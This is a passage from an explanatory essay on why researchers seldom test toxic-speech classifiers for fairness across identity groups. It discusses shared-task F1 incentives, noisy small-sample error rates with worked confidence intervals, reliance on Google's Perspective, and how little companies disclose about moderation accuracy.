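Much of the field's progress comes through shared tasks, in which many teams build classifiers for the same dataset. The organisers usually rank the entries by overall F1, and mistakes about a small group barely change this score.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 comments, of which 800 are toxic. A classifier catches 640 of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 200 harmless ones, so its F1 is 78.0%. The test set includes 44 harmless comments about gay people, and the classifier wrongly flags 22 of them. Its false positive rate (FPR) is 50% for these comments and about 2% for the other harmless ones. Correcting all 22 mistakes would raise F1 to 79.1%, but so would catching 14 more toxic comments on any subject. A team competing on F1 therefore has no particular reason to look at the comments about gay people.

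Kiritchenko and colleagues list optimising "measures of fairness besides overall accuracy" among the field's challenges, but they don't say that rankings caused researchers to neglect fairness. That is an inference, and Jigsaw's competition gives it some support, since thousands of teams worked on bias once it affected their score. Rankings can explain why researchers had little incentive to test for fairness, but many could still have added a table of error rates by group to their papers with little extra work.

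### Missing author data and doubtful labels

Fairness tests that group comments by author require information about each author. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* says that data on an author's race are only sometimes available and that the main resources for studying racial bias have no confirmed dialect labels. Tests based on the identities that comments mention do not face this obstacle.

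Researchers can also estimate author data. Huang and others inferred race and three other attributes from Twitter profiles and found unequal error rates in all five languages they studied. Davidson and colleagues, who used a dialect model, had found the N-word with "-a" and "bitch" more often in black-aligned tweets, but Huang and others found these words more strongly associated with white authors. Either method can misjudge an author's race, so missing author data also make the tests that researchers do run less reliable.

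Doubts about labels are a weaker explanation. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2018 study that questioned 10–15% of the labels in two widely used datasets, and Borkan and colleagues warn that their own measures assume reliable labels. Neither team gives this as a reason not to test. An F1 score depends on the same labels, so a researcher who trusts them enough to publish F1 has little reason to reject them for measuring error rates by group. The one good reason for extra caution is that raters may make more mistakes on one group's comments, which distorts a comparison between groups more than it distorts an overall score.

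### Small groups and noisy error rates

Even with perfect labels, a test set may contain too few comments about a group. Suppose it has 50 harmless comments about deaf people and the classifier flags 5 of them. The measured FPR is 10%. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of comments and z is 1.96. With p = 0.10 and n = 50, this gives 0.129 ± 0.085, or 4.3% to 21.4%. If the FPR for other comments is 5%, the classifier might treat comments about deaf people no worse than the rest, or it might flag them four times as often. Larger samples narrow the range:

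| Harmless comments about the group | Flagged | Measured FPR | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |

Because the sample is so small, the classifier's real FPR could be as high as 7% even if it flags none of the 50 comments.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about deaf people and 5% of all other harmless comments. With 50 harmless comments about deaf people, a tester has less than a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To raise the chance to 80%, the tester needs about 185 such comments, even if the false positive rate for other comments is known exactly.

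Collecting that many comments can be expensive. Jigsaw paid people to check 450,000 comments for mentions of identities, and they found 10,997 that mention homosexuality and 2,499 that mention transgender people. At those rates, finding 185 harmless comments would require checking about 10,600 comments for mentions of homosexuality and 42,000 for mentions of transgender people. The real numbers would be higher, because Jigsaw had preselected some of the comments as likely to mention an identity. Testing for missed abuse would require checking even more comments, since only about a fifth of those about transgender people were toxic.

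Borkan and colleagues say they chose which identities to label partly so that each would have enough examples. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* says that researchers usually study and reduce only one bias at a time because their resources are limited. Limited data and resources are therefore among the better-supported explanations for narrow testing.

A shortage of comments about some groups does not explain why researchers would run no fairness test at all. In Jigsaw's data, more than 46,000 harmless comments mention women, which is enough to estimate a false positive rate precisely. For rarer groups, researchers can generate test sentences from templates with little effort, as Dixon and colleagues did, and these sentences would at least reveal a classifier's crudest failures.

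### Borrowed criteria and separate fields

Hardt and colleagues devised their criterion for decisions such as lending, and applying it to abuse means choosing between the author's reading and the target's reading. Having to choose may have discouraged some researchers, but no survey of the field offers this as an explanation. The timing also counts against it, because Dixon and colleagues compared false positive and false negative rates across identity terms within two years of the criterion's proposal.

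The borrowed vocabulary has more clearly caused confusion. Kiritchenko and colleagues say the main aim of algorithmic fairness is to produce outputs that are "equally accurate" for all parts of the population, which is closer to accuracy parity than to equality of opportunity. Borkan and colleagues call their definition "similar to" equality of odds. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* calls the whole literature's terminology chaotic. A researcher could easily run one kind of fairness test and believe it covered the others.

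According to the same survey, social scientists who study harassment and computer scientists who build classifiers work "in silos", so people may design a classifier without understanding the abuse it should catch. This division helps explain poor definitions and careless data collection. It explains missing error rates less convincingly, because computing them takes no social science, and the people who built Jigsaw's classifier also measured its bias.

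The division between researchers and the people who decide how to moderate may matter more. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024) compares citations of the 2017 paper that introduced the Davidson dataset. Google Scholar listed 2,861 citations, while Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries, listed two. If few officials use the research, few will ask researchers which users' comments the classifiers wrongly flag. This is an inference, though, and policy documents may draw on research without citing it. Platforms may also use academic methods without saying so publicly.

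Researchers may also assume that detecting abuse already serves minorities, since minorities receive so much of it, though this too is an inference. Kiritchenko and colleagues argue that protecting people from abuse is necessary for everyone to speak freely, but they also warn that moderation can silence the people it should protect. Black activists, for example, have reported that Facebook deleted posts about their own experiences of racism. If this assumption were the main reason fairness is rarely tested, we would expect researchers to at least check that their classifiers protect every minority, but coverage has been very uneven. In 2019, *Time* magazine reported that Facebook's hate speech detection worked in only 40 languages.

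All the evidence for these explanations is indirect, because it comes from what researchers published, not from asking them why they left out fairness tests. Weak incentives combined with the cost of labelled data fit the published work best. They would explain why there was a burst of fairness research when Jigsaw supplied labelled data and rewarded less biased entries, and why many papers still report only overall accuracy.

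### Relying on one company's tool

Many researchers used an existing classifier instead of building one. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 140 used Perspective as a measurement tool. Any bias in Perspective's scores directly affects the findings of those papers.

Perspective was free, fast, available in 18 languages and backed by Google. Once it was part of well-known benchmarks, newcomers had to use it to compare their results with earlier work. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers kept using it for these reasons even after they knew about its biases. Researchers who use a standard tool may also feel that checking it is someone else's job, although Hartmann and colleagues don't claim this.

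Anyone could test Perspective for fairness by sending it labelled comments and computing error rates by group, as several of the audits described earlier did. But Hartmann and colleagues call the disparities found this way "measurable but not explicable". Jigsaw did not document who the raters were, so an outside researcher who found that Perspective flagged too much African American English could not tell whether the cause was the raters, their instructions or the choice of text.

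Relying on Perspective also made some biases harder to notice. Researchers trained new classifiers on data labeled by Perspective and then used Perspective to evaluate them, so a classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would score well. When another team rescored a benchmark of 37 language models with a later version of Perspective, the models' ranking changed.

With Perspective about to close, Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would run themselves. Several of these would help with fairness tests, including separate results for every language, published information about the raters, and a public record of what each audit found and what changed as a result. Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that both keeps citable versions and states clearly what it measures.

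They say there is no alternative because universities and conferences treat building shared tools as service work and give little credit for it. Labelled test sets for small groups may also earn little credit, since they take a lot of work and produce no new method. Funding is another obstacle, because research grants end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. Privacy is also an obstacle, since a classifier that considers who is speaking needs personal data about people who may already be targets of abuse.

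### What companies disclose

The companies that moderate the most text could run far better tests than academics, but they seldom publish error rates by group. Meta claims that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, for example, but that figure is an average over all users. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's failures are well documented partly because Jigsaw published its own bias tests and training data. Nothing comparable exists for its closed competitors, so the heavier criticism of Perspective does not show that it was worse. Other companies may have learned from that criticism that publishing such figures attracts it.

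Outsiders are also losing the means to check for themselves, because platforms have restricted researchers' access to data since 2024. Some of what the public knows comes from leaks. York and McSherry, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, open their call for accountability with a figure from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, about mistakes by Meta's software for detecting terrorist content.

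The Santa Clara Principles, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-society groups helped write, call on companies to aim for accuracy and non-discrimination when detecting content. They also encourage companies to publish accuracy data and allow outside audits of their systems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. These figures could show that a classifier fails Hungarian speakers, but not that it fails speakers of a particular English dialect, and the requirement doesn't cover Arabic or Hindi.

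A platform can't calculate each group's false positive rate (FPR) from successful appeals alone. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups and restores 100 of each group's posts on appeal, and that these are all the harmless posts it removed. If the first group wrote 10,000 harmless posts and the second wrote 2,000, the FPR is 1% for the first and 5% for the second, even though their appeal figures are identical. To calculate these rates, the platform would have to label a random sample of each group's posts, including the ones it never flagged.
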